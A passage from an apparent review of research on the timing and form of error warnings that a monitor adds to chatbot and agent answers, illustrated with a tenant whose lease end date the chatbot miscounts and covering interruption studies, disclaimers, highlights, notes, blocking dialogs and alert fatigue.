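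Seventeen players liked the negotiated method best, but nine ranked it third or last. Players generally saved the most jumpers and matched fastest with the method they preferred. In the spell-checker experiment by Gadala and colleagues, by contrast, people chose the better threshold no more often than the worse one. Users may therefore be better at choosing when to receive warnings than how sensitive the monitor should be, because they feel interruptions directly but rarely find out about errors the monitor missed.

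The results only partly apply to a chatbot. The game kept running during interruptions, so players could lose a jumper in any second they spent away from it, while the tenant can stop reading and lose nothing. Immediate warnings should therefore do less harm in a chat. The weakness of the negotiated method is more serious there. Players left some matches undone, and if the tenant never opens a warning, the wrong date stays in the letter. A mark next to the date is a reasonable start, but the tenant may need a warning that is harder to ignore before sending the letter.

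### Interrupting at a breakpoint

Mediated warnings work only if the program can detect a good moment to show them. The usual choice is a breakpoint, the moment after people finish one part of a task and before they start thinking about the next. Bailey and Konstan (2006) found that people interrupted during a task took longer, made more errors, and felt more annoyance and anxiety than when they were interrupted between tasks. Someone reading a chatbot's answer is in the middle of a task the whole time, so the service needs to use smaller breaks within that task.

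In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) looked for such breaks by showing 25 people screen recordings of three tasks and asking them to mark where one step ended and the next began. The tasks were correcting a document, summarising a short film and finding a publication on the web. The researchers predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the boundaries most viewers agreed on, such as just after a correction, and the worst would be in the middle of a step, such as while someone was typing a correction.

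Sixteen other people then did the tasks. In three of the four conditions, a full-screen window interrupted them with a paragraph of news, and they had to pick a headline for it. An experimenter watched their screens and triggered the window at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment or a random one. In the fourth condition, nothing interrupted them.

| Rating | Worst moment compared with best | Random moment compared with best |
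|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 56% higher | 43% higher |
| Frustration | 49% higher | 20% higher |
| Time pressure | 55% higher | 37% higher |

People also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments than at the worst. The timing had no measurable effect on how long they took to finish or to get back to work, although the log recorded times only to the nearest second.

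The random condition is the fairest comparison for a designer, because a service that ignores timing will interrupt at both good and bad moments. The evidence from that comparison is weaker, since only the difference in time pressure between the best and random moments was statistically significant. Some of the damage at the worst moments also came from the window covering a film while it played, a problem that doesn't arise when reading text that stays on the screen.

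A real service also needs software to find the breakpoints. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a program that predicts them from events such as finishing a line of code or adding a shape to a diagram. It also summarises an experiment with the program, published in 2008. Sixteen people spent about two hours programming or drawing diagrams, and each received 16 notifications. Half were relevant to the task, such as a link to useful code, and half were of general interest. The program either delivered a notification at once or held it until the next breakpoint it detected.

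Holding notifications until a breakpoint in the user's task reduced frustration by 20% and the time people took to acknowledge the notifications by 25%. The average wait was about 90 seconds. These improvements occurred even though the program detected only 59% of breakpoints in programming and 52% in diagram editing. People wanted notifications relevant to their current work at smaller breakpoints, while they were still doing that work, and general notifications after larger parts of the task.

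An error warning is about as relevant as a notification can be, so these results favour showing it early, at the next small break. Waiting 90 seconds would be too long, since the tenant could finish reading the answer by then. But Iqbal and Bailey also report that nobody has shown a benefit from waiting for very fine breakpoints instead of interrupting at once. If the end of a sentence is that fine a breakpoint, waiting for it gains little. The end of a paragraph, such as the one that explains the notice period, is a better place to show the warning.

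### How long a warning can wait

Waiting for a better moment reduces the cost of the interruption but gives the user time to act on the error. Let c₁ be the cost of interrupting now and c₂ the lower cost of interrupting at the next breakpoint. As before, p is the probability that the text is wrong and b is the benefit of catching the error. If q is the chance that the user acts on the text before the breakpoint comes, waiting is worthwhile when:

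c₁ − c₂ > p · q · b

Suppose the monitor estimates a 60% chance of an error, and an interruption costs the tenant €2 in mid-sentence but €1 at the end of the paragraph, so waiting saves €1. For the lease's end date, where b is €200, the warning can wait only if q is below 1/(0.6 × 200), or about 0.8%. For the removal van, where b is €40, the limit is about 4%. For a typo, where b is €1, the limit is above 100%, so the warning can always wait.

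While the tenant is still reading about the notice period, they almost certainly won't send the letter in the next ten seconds, so even the warning about the end date can wait until the end of the paragraph. Once the finished letter is on the screen, the tenant may copy it at any moment, so the warning should appear immediately. The formula leaves out the time the tenant spends reading text based on the wrong date, which is a reason to warn somewhat earlier.

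For the same reason, the warning needs a deadline in case no breakpoint comes. In Oasis, every notification has a time limit, after which the program delivers it regardless. Iqbal and Bailey suggest limits of 114 to 190 seconds, depending on the size of the breakpoint the program is waiting for. In a chat, the sensible deadline is the first piece of text the tenant could use on its own, such as the letter.

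### Holding text back or flagging it later

A service can avoid some interruptions by holding back text until the monitor has checked it. If the monitor finds an error, the model can repair it, or the service can show the text with a warning attached. Streaming the text immediately and adding the warning later avoids the delay, but the user may read and believe the error first.

The delay depends on how much text the service holds back. Suppose the model writes 25 tokens a second and each check takes one second. Holding back a whole 400-token answer would delay the first word by 17 seconds. Holding back one 100-token paragraph at a time would delay it by 5 seconds. After that, the tenant would notice a pause only if a check was slow or a paragraph needed repair, because reading a paragraph takes about 19 seconds and a new one is ready every 4.

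Waits of this length do little harm. Tan and colleagues had 240 people use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for three writing or advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend considering a career change. The wait for the first token was 2, 9 or 20 seconds and stayed the same for each person throughout.

| | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a delay | 24–29% | 61–73% | 80–83% |
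| Thoughtfulness of the answers (1–7) | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

People who waited longer rated the answers as more thoughtful, and those who waited 9 seconds also found them slightly more useful than those who waited 2. The longer waits did not lead people to write fewer prompts, report a heavier workload or trust the answers less. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, 14% suspected a technical problem, and only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive.

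On this evidence, holding back a paragraph for five seconds is acceptable, and holding back a whole answer for 17 seconds may be. But the participants were paid, and each experienced only one speed, so the experiment doesn't show how someone used to instant answers would react to a sudden wait. The delay also came only before the first token, whereas a slow check could pause the text partway through.

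A more serious concern is that people in this experiment found delayed answers more thoughtful, even though the delay did not improve them. If a pause for checking has the same effect, it will make an answer seem more thoughtful even when the monitor misses an error. Trust ratings didn't rise with the delay, which is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment didn't measure whether people accepted more wrong answers.

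Holding back a paragraph at a time suits fast monitors, such as probes and models that check one step. If a check takes a minute, such as a web search for each claim, the only practical choice is to flag errors later. Holding back paragraphs also can't help with errors that become visible only later in the answer, such as when the letter contradicts a paragraph the tenant has already read.

### Assistants that speak up unasked

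Recent experiments on AI assistants show how people react when an AI speaks up without being asked. They are indirect evidence of how people would react to a monitor, because most tested helpful facts or suggestions, and none tested warnings that an AI's own answer was wrong.

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection of judgments about timing. Groups of two to four people discussed a research topic or planned a trip or event by text chat. Afterwards they wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have added. For each message, group members marked the best point in the chat to add it and the range of turns in which they would have welcomed it. The resulting test, PITCH, contains 384 messages and 1,091 judgments from 89 people.

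People were fairly flexible about timing. A typical acceptable range was six turns long, and 77% of the messages had at least one turn that everybody accepted. The researchers then asked 15 language models to place the same messages. With access to the whole chat, the models chose a turn that at least one member accepted in 92.7% of cases. When they saw the chat one turn at a time and had to decide live, this fell to 50.5%. They placed the message too early for everyone in 46.4% of these cases, and too late in only 1.0%. Outsiders who made the same live decisions were too early less often, in 39.7% of cases.

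The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 92.8% of cases, they said they spoke because the message was relevant to the current turn. They explicitly considered waiting for a better moment in only 0.14%. In terms of the formula above, the models estimated the value of the message but hardly ever compared how disruptive it would be now with how disruptive it would be later.

A monitor can't flag an error before it exists, so its flags are less likely than questions to come too early in this sense. For example, a model may ask whether the tenant will really hand in the letter on 10 March while the tenant is still reading about the rent, although the question would be easier to answer next to the letter. Wang, Yu and colleagues point out that a chat program can insert a late message at an earlier point in the conversation. A monitor could similarly attach a late flag to the date instead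 of adding a message at the bottom. That makes the error easier to find, but a tenant who has scrolled past may not see the flag.

*Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments with programmers. In the first, an assistant called Codellaborator made suggestions when the programmer had been inactive for a while. Programmers sometimes felt interrupted because they were still thinking. In the second, an assistant used the state of the code editor to decide when to make suggestions. It made programmers more productive than an assistant that waited for questions, but they preferred it only when its suggestions were limited in number and well spaced.

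In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people a text editor for a week in which AI helpers offered suggestions at moments the writers had specified, such as after a pause. The writers often ignored the suggestions to avoid losing their flow. The researchers point out that a pause may mean a writer is concentrating, stuck or rereading. A chatbot that waits for the tenant to stop scrolling has the same problem, because the tenant may be resting or checking the date against the contract.

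Better sensors can help tell these states apart. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, measured the skin response and mouse movements of 32 people answering factual survey questions. A program learned each person's normal pattern and offered an explanation when it detected signs of difficulty. With help timed this way, the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 62%. Help worked less well when it came at random moments or when the person seemed to be coping.

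Waiting for signs that the user is struggling has a basic flaw as a way to time error warnings. A tenant who reads a wrong date in a fluent answer probably feels no difficulty, so the system would show no warning when it matters most. These signs are better suited to postponing a warning than to deciding whether one is needed.

Kotalwar and colleagues ran the closest test of error warnings, although the errors were the users' rather than the AI's. In their experiment, 117 adults solved calculus problems on paper with help from an AI tutor based on GPT-5.6 Sol. One version of the tutor received only what the learner typed. A second could also view the paper through a phone camera when the learner asked a question. A third checked the paper at regular intervals and could speak without being asked, often to point out an error or suggest a next step.

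Learners found the unrequested messages supportive rather than intrusive, and about a third wanted more of them, but the three groups' scores on a later test did not differ detectably. The tenant's situation is also different. A learner is there to find out what they did wrong, while the tenant wants a finished letter and may have less patience for a false warning.

### When the user has stopped watching

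AI agents change the problem because they may work for minutes at a time while nobody is reading. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the agent's log hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. Eleven switched to other work during the wait, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

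These users wanted help during the wait, but only if they could start it themselves and ignore it easily, with no pop-ups. Pu and colleagues therefore built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's that reads the agent's work and lists decisions the user may want to review. Sixteen people tried it while an agent built a web application or made a video. They spent less time away from the task and noticed instructions they had forgotten to give. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing.

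Sidecar shows decisions without judging whether they are wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would react to an alarm. A quiet list works well for doubtful decisions that are easy to reverse, but a user who has gone to another window won't see a serious error there, and the agent will keep building on it. For serious errors, it makes more sense to pause the agent and notify the user.

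### Just before the user acts

The last opportunity to warn the user is just before they use the answer, which the service can sometimes detect. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, 90.1% of participants copied text from the chatbot at least once. That share is probably higher than in everyday chats because their tasks called for a written result, but the tenant's task does too. A warning about the wrong date could appear when the tenant copies the letter.

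Copying is still an imperfect signal. Only 45.8% of the participants ever pasted anything, so much of the copied text may have gone unused. The service also gets no signal if, for example, the tenant writes the date in a calendar or phones the removal company. A warning shown when the tenant copies text can therefore back up an earlier flag but can't replace it. The signal is much more reliable when an agent sends the letter itself, because the service can hold the message until the tenant has confirmed the date.

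A warning this late has to be short enough to read before the person acts. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for spoken warnings in driving, flying and cooking. A driver can react quickly to "Slow down!" but may brake too hard without knowing why. A sentence that explains where another car is coming from allows a better reaction but may end too late. The researchers trained a program to choose when to give each warning and how long to make it, accounting for the time people need to understand and react. It succeeded over 40% more often than methods that ignored these delays, though only with simulated people.

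The tenant has more time than the driver because a letter can wait. The service can put the essential point first ("Check the end date: 30 April or 31 May?") and keep the explanation below it for as long as the tenant needs.

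## What form the warning should take

A warning about the lease's end date works only if the tenant doubts the date, checks it against the contract and then changes the letter. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) call these steps skepticism, verification and reliance, and point out that each can happen without the next. The tenant may doubt the date but send the letter anyway, or may check it, miscount as the chatbot did, and conclude that it is right. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI answers. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism, so when a warning has no effect, it is usually unclear which step failed.

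Warnings range from a line of small print to a box that covers the answer. The more attention a warning takes, the more it has to improve people's decisions to be worthwhile. A warning that leads people to reject right answers along with wrong ones may do more harm than good.

### A standing disclaimer

The easiest warning for a company to add is a fixed line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". In the review by Blanchard and colleagues, general warnings like this had the weakest and most mixed effects. Kıyak and colleagues showed that line to medical students and found no change in how readily they took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues drew people's attention to the source of AI-generated claims, which made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

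A standing disclaimer appears on right and wrong answers alike, so it provides no evidence about whether a particular answer is right. It can make people more careful, but they still have to find any errors themselves.

General warnings had a larger effect in a task that people could do well unaided. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants played clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures and was wrong about ten, all with the same narrow majority of 60% to 40%. The table shows how many of the wrong suggestions people accepted.

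| Experiment | Warning | Accepted without it | Accepted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 29% | 13% |
| 2 (198 adults) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | About 30% | 17% |
| 3 (243 adults) | Same as in experiment 2 | 35% | 32% |

The warnings did not make people reject good advice. In all three experiments, warned and unwarned participants made similarly few errors on the pictures the AI got right.

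The third experiment repeated the second, but the warning's benefit almost disappeared while people had the AI's help. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people after the researchers switched the AI off. Unwarned participants then still misjudged 24% of the pictures that the AI had got wrong, while warned participants misjudged 15% and people who had never had AI help misjudged 6%. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant.

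The wording of the warning may matter less than the first experiment suggests. A third group in that experiment read the same information put positively, that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, and accepted 20% of the wrong suggestions. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error over the accuracy, but the gap between 20% and 13% could be due to chance.

People who did the third experiment without AI misjudged only 4% of the critical pictures in the first phase, so anyone the warning prompted to look again could see the answer. Checking is slightly harder for the tenant, who has the contract at hand but has to work out the end date, and someone asking about film trivia has nothing to look at again.

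A general warning can also change how people use a system, but that change doesn't show that they make fewer mistakes. *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a study of 252 school students, some of whom were told that their mathematics tutor might make errors. Although the tutor behaved identically for everyone, the warned students asked for significantly more hints, which is different from checking what it had already told them.

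Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, measured checking and reliance separately. They showed screenshots of a chatbot to 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Half of them saw generic source labels under each answer and a note that the answer might be incomplete and was worth checking. This group reported a stronger intention to check the answer than the other half did (4.72 compared with 4.41 on a seven-point scale), but almost the same intention to rely on it (4.97 compared with 5.03). More of them also opened a panel with source information (42% compared with 27%), though this difference could be due to chance. They apparently planned to check the answer and still expected to follow it, which is reasonable if the answer turns out to be right.

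Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) made the most useful comparison of a disclaimer with other forms in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and two pictures of jars of chickpeas or jellybeans to estimate. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o that was deliberately wrong about half the time, and answered again. The first group got the plain advice. The second got the advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". The third saw the model's less certain words highlighted, and the fourth got the reasoning without the final answer. The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

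| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

All three changes led people to accept less wrong advice, but only the disclaimer did so without also leading them to accept less right advice. It alone significantly improved the ratio between the two, from 1.17 to 1.62. That result is less secure than it looks, because Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and the disclaimer brought no such improvement with the jars. None of the changes significantly affected how many questions people finally got right.

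The experiment also favoured the disclaimer in two ways. Participants had already worked out an answer, so they could compare the advice with it, whereas the tenant will probably read the chatbot's date before working one out. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, too few to show whether it would still work after many repetitions.

### Hedged wording

A hedge puts the doubt into the sentence itself, as in "the lease probably ends on 30 April". Unlike a standing disclaimer, it can vary from claim to claim. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so accurate hedges should help.

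There is less evidence on hedges than on the other forms. Kim and others, as described in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, tested first-person and impersonal hedges in answers from a medical search engine. Zhou and colleagues tested expressions of confidence in trivia answers that people could either accept or look up for themselves. The later paper *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this work and related work on highlighting, noting that some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on answers appropriately and others don't.

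Hedges also have practical drawbacks for a monitor. The monitor can add one only to text that the service is still holding back, and a hedge doesn't tell the tenant what to check. Hedges also don't work in text that the user will pass on, since the tenant can't send the landlord a letter saying that the lease will probably end on 30 April. The letter needs a definite date, with the doubt expressed outside it.

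A blunter alternative is a statement that the system has no information on a point. Blanchard and colleagues report that such statements have changed what people do, but they doubt that a company's chatbot would provide them unprompted.

### Highlighted passages

A highlight directs the user to a particular place in the answer, and its value depends on what the colour represents. Bo and colleagues marked words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A word can have a low probability because the model could have phrased the same point in several ways, so the marks appeared in both right and wrong advice, and people became more wary of both.

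That would be a bad trade-off for an accurate chatbot. In the logic task, highlighting prevented people from accepting 18 of every 100 pieces of wrong advice and 14 of every 100 pieces of right advice. If 5% of 1,000 pieces of advice were wrong, highlighting would prevent 9 bad decisions and 133 good ones. The two effects would balance only if about 44% of the advice were wrong. These estimates are rough because the figures cover only cases where people first disagreed with the advice, and the drop in acceptance of right advice could be due to chance. But they show why a highlight needs a detector that marks wrong text much more often than right text.

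Accurate highlights appeal to users. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) asked 208 IBM employees to rate ways of showing how well an answer matched a source text beside it. The answers contained planted errors. One design coloured everything on a scale from red to green, a second coloured only the doubtful parts, and a third added numerical scores. Each design had one version that marked whole phrases and another that marked single words.

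People most liked answers in which every phrase was coloured. This design also means readers don't have to guess what unmarked text means. Colouring single words worked less well in longer answers. In the second of two experiments, where one answer had 39 marked terms, people found an answer with every word coloured harder to check than one with no marks. A monitor should therefore highlight the whole phrase "the lease ends on 30 April", even if its probe reacted only to the "30".

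Do and colleagues measured opinions and did not test whether people made better decisions. Their colours were also more dependable than a real monitor's would be, because they assigned the scores by hand in the first experiment and calculated them in the second by comparing the text with a correct version.

Colours of different strength are a kind of graded alarm, which shows how likely a problem is instead of only sounding or staying silent. Human-factors researchers have studied such alarms since work by Sorkin and colleagues in 1988. Their advantage is clearest when errors are rare. In the earlier example with 5% of answers wrong, only about half of the monitor's 925 flags were correct. Suppose the monitor divides the same flags into strong and weak ones, depending on its evidence:

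| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| Weak flag | 150 | 425 | 26% |

The monitor is no more accurate, but the tenant can now tell a probable error from a faint suspicion. A designer can also give the two flags different forms, such as a faint underline for the weak one and a note for the strong one. The numbers here are invented, and this approach helps only if the monitor is right more often when it is more confident. If it isn't, as with the word probabilities in Bo and colleagues' experiment, a stronger colour makes an unfounded warning more alarming.

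### A note on what may be wrong

A highlight only shows the tenant where to look. A note can also give the correct count, which the tenant can check against the clause in a few seconds.

Early evidence suggests that such notes help more than a general warning. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025), 18 people took a quiz on American history with help from a chatbot that retrieves passages from a textbook. A third of the chatbot's answers were correct, a third contained subtle errors or biased wording, and a third contained errors meant to be obvious. One group saw no warning, another saw the standard line that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and another saw a note about the specific problem. The table shows the share of questions each group answered correctly.

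| Chatbot's answer | No warning | Standard warning | Specific note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Subtle error | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Obvious error | 56% | 69% | 81% |

The researchers report statistically significant differences between the groups. But each group had about six people, so one participant who knew a lot of history could noticeably raise a group's score. The "obvious" errors also misled people more often than the subtle ones, so the questions may have differed in difficulty.

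The main danger of this form is that the note itself may be mistaken, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how people respond when it is. Yeadon and colleagues' experiment showed that a monitor can wrongly flag a specific step in sound reasoning. A detailed but false explanation may well be more convincing than a vague warning, so a note should give the user enough information to reject it if it's wrong. In the tenant's case, the note should show the clause and the calculation.

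A note can usefully point out a contradiction within the answer, because the user can verify it without outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer eight hard factual questions each, with help from a fictitious AI called Theta that was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, it answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

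Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planned which ones, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. People still accepted 70% of the answers that contradicted themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them. The chatbot's answer to the tenant also contradicts itself, since it correctly summarises a clause that rules out 30 April. A note that puts the two statements side by side would spare the tenant from having to spot the contradiction.

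When a monitor can't identify the specific error, it may still be able to describe the kind of mistake the chatbot tends to make. Cabrera and colleagues (also covered in Blanchard and colleagues' review) gave people descriptions of where an AI tends to fail. In three domains, people then detected more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately. A chatbot that often miscounts notice periods could show such a description beside every answer about leases, but not beside its other answers.

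### How much the note has to spell out

A longer note is clearer but takes more time to read. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) studied this trade-off under severe time pressure. The 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and clicked on any that became critical. A briefing before each scene described some of the problems to come, and a voice assistant gave alerts during the scene.

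One version of the assistant described each problem in full ("drone 3, battery low"), in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The other version tracked what each participant already knew. If the briefing had covered drone 3's battery, that version could say only "battery low" and use the time saved to report something new.

People understood the short alerts almost as well as the full ones. After a short alert, they found a problem it referred to 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% after a full alert, and they clicked about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert. They detected 85.8% of all problems with the adaptive assistant and 78.5% with the non-adaptive one. The advantage was largest when the briefing had covered few of the problems, because the adaptive assistant mentioned 94% of the problems the briefing had left out, while the non-adaptive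 one mentioned only 38%.

Short wording alone may not explain the improvement, since the adaptive assistant also chose which problems to mention and when. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate these effects. Short alerts also became less reliable when they could refer to more problems. People found 97.3% of the problems that full alerts named, but only 72.7% of those covered by the most ambiguous alerts.

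The tenant isn't under this kind of time pressure, but the same principle can keep a note short. A note attached to the date doesn't need to repeat the date or its location. The tenant has just told the chatbot about handing in the letter on 10 March, so the note can leave that out too. It does have to state the rule that the chatbot misapplied. "Notice must end on the last day of a month: 31 May?" would probably be enough for this tenant, but someone who hadn't read the clause would need a link to it.

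### A prompt to check

A prompt to check leaves some of the work to the user. A link to a source is the gentlest version, since it makes checking easier without requiring it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
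|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources shown without an explanation made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what a warning should achieve. Agreement with wrong answers was high because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had got right.

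However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one got the question right only 37% of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Those who had sources but didn't open them got it right 24% of the time. Blanchard and colleagues therefore distinguish attempted from successful verification. A tenant given a link to the whole contract could open it and still miss the error, while a link that opens at the notice clause would make successful verification more likely.

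A stronger prompt interrupts the user's reading. *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes a tool that places checkpoints in an AI's answer, sentence by sentence, and asks the user to consider typical kinds of distortion. It doesn't label sentences as right or wrong. In a study with 16 people, the checkpoints significantly improved their ability to filter out distorted claims. Checking this way took more time and mental effort than using a tool in which a language model gives the verdict.

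A tool that withholds its verdict can't persuade anyone that a correct sentence is wrong, but it also can't show the user which sentences deserve attention. If an answer has 20 sentences and one error, the user may have to check 19 sound sentences to find it. The project's description also claims that the tool builds lasting habits of checking, which a study of this size can't establish. A monitor could combine the two approaches by placing a checkpoint only at the doubtful date and asking the tenant to count the two months, without suggesting an answer.

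Leaving out the conclusion demands still more effort from the user. Bo and colleagues' fourth group had to work out for themselves which answer the advice supported. In the jar task, this meant doing the last step of the calculation. There, 57% of people moved their estimate at all towards bad advice, compared with 85% of those who got plain advice. But the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%, and relative to the time they had spent on their own first estimate, people took nearly twice as long over the advice. A chatbot that gave the tenant only the clause and the delivery date would avoid stating a wrong end date, but it would leave the tenant to do the calculation they had asked for.

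### A block that must be dismissed

The most demanding warnings interrupt the user's main task and force a decision. Egelman (2007), writing about browser security, calls these active warnings. Passive warnings, such as a coloured symbol beside a website's address, let the user carry on. People often don't notice them, and those who do may not believe them because they trust the look of the website more. A small warning beside a fluent, well-organised answer could fail in the same way.

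In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong tested active and passive warnings on 60 people who thought they were in a study of online shopping. The researchers sent them fake messages that led to fraudulent websites, and 97% fell for at least one. Of the participants who then saw an active warning, 79% heeded it, while only one participant heeded the passive warning.

This is the largest difference between two forms of warning in any of these experiments, but two features of the setting favoured the active warning. Every warning was true, because the researchers had built the fraudulent sites themselves. With the monitor in the earlier example, about half of the blocks would be false alarms. Leaving the website was also an obvious safe response. The tenant can't abandon the letter and still needs a date to put in it.

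A block therefore has to offer a decision that the tenant can make. A box that says "This answer may contain an error" above an OK button interrupts the tenant but is no more informative than a disclaimer. If the box instead shows 30 April and 31 May with the clause beneath them, the tenant can decide immediately which date is right. Because the tenant has to respond to any box, blocks are best reserved for strong flags on text where a mistake would be serious, and tenants will start to ignore them if they appear often.

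### What people like and what helps them

Users' ratings are a poor guide to which form of warning works. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised people's rating of how well Theta had justified it from 2.8 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. Yet participants' own answers were no better with the explanations, and possibly worse.

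Other experiments found a similar mismatch. In the pilot by Zhu and colleagues, the group without warnings found the chatbot easiest to use and scored lowest on the answers that contained errors. In another study from Blanchard and colleagues' review, by Spatharioti and colleagues, people choosing a car enjoyed searching with a language model more than with a traditional search engine, even when their decisions were less accurate. In all three of Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants who accepted the most wrong suggestions also tended to rate the AI as the most helpful. Nobody told them which of their diagnoses were wrong, so they had little chance to learn otherwise.

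People's confidence in their own decisions is no more dependable. When Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words in the logic task, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice. Highlighting also lowered their ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness. The employees in Do and colleagues' study instead trusted the AI more when its answers were coloured, even though the errors were the same. Many had already spotted those errors, and the colours confirmed their judgement. People in Bo and colleagues' task had no such confirmation and couldn't tell whether a red word meant anything.

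An assistant can improve people's decisions without making them less satisfied. Participants in Das and colleagues' experiment rated the adaptive assistant helpful in 93% of scenes and the other assistant in 84%, and they didn't find the task any more demanding with the adaptive one. The adaptive assistant mostly told people things they didn't already know, and its alerts were always true.

Some participants in Zhu and colleagues' pilot asked why a system that could warn them about an error couldn't just give them the right answer. Often it can, through silent repair, but not when the monitor has no reliable correction or when the answer depends on something only the user knows.

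## Why people stop heeding repeated warnings

Most experiments on the form of a warning show each person only a few. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could see hundreds in a year, and people respond less as warnings accumulate. This decline, called alert fatigue, has three main causes:

| Cause | What the tenant does | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Stops noticing a mark that always looks the same | Every exposure, even if all the warnings are right |
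| Learned disbelief | Notices the mark but expects a false alarm | Every false alarm |
| Overload | Takes the mark seriously but has too many to check | Many warnings at once |

The causes often occur together but call for different remedies. A new colour may help a tenant who has stopped noticing the marks, but it won't convince one who has checked ten of them and found nothing wrong.

### Habituation to a familiar warning

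People pay less attention to something they have seen before because the brain unconsciously compares it with its memory of earlier exposures. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in two experiments with computer security warnings.

In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Every day they rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times. Half the warnings always looked the same. The others appeared once with a warning symbol, once with a red background, once with a jiggling animation and once with a zooming one. The researchers mixed in ordinary software screens, some of them new each day, to separate habituation from tiredness.

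Activity in the brain's visual areas fell with repetition, and people looked at fewer points on each warning, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Both measures fell less for warnings that varied. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. An earlier brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a sharp drop after only the second exposure.

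Looking less at a familiar warning does no harm if people recognise it and still do the right thing, so the second experiment tested whether they do. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to download and rank three apps from an unfamiliar app store. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and had checked that they knew the list. Each student saw about five of these screens a day.

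| Appearance of the screen | Risky apps rejected at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed each time | 87% | 76% |

Varying the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional screen lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the varied one. Over the roughly 71 screens a typical student saw, the odds fell to about a seventh of their starting level with the fixed design and to a little under half with the varied one.

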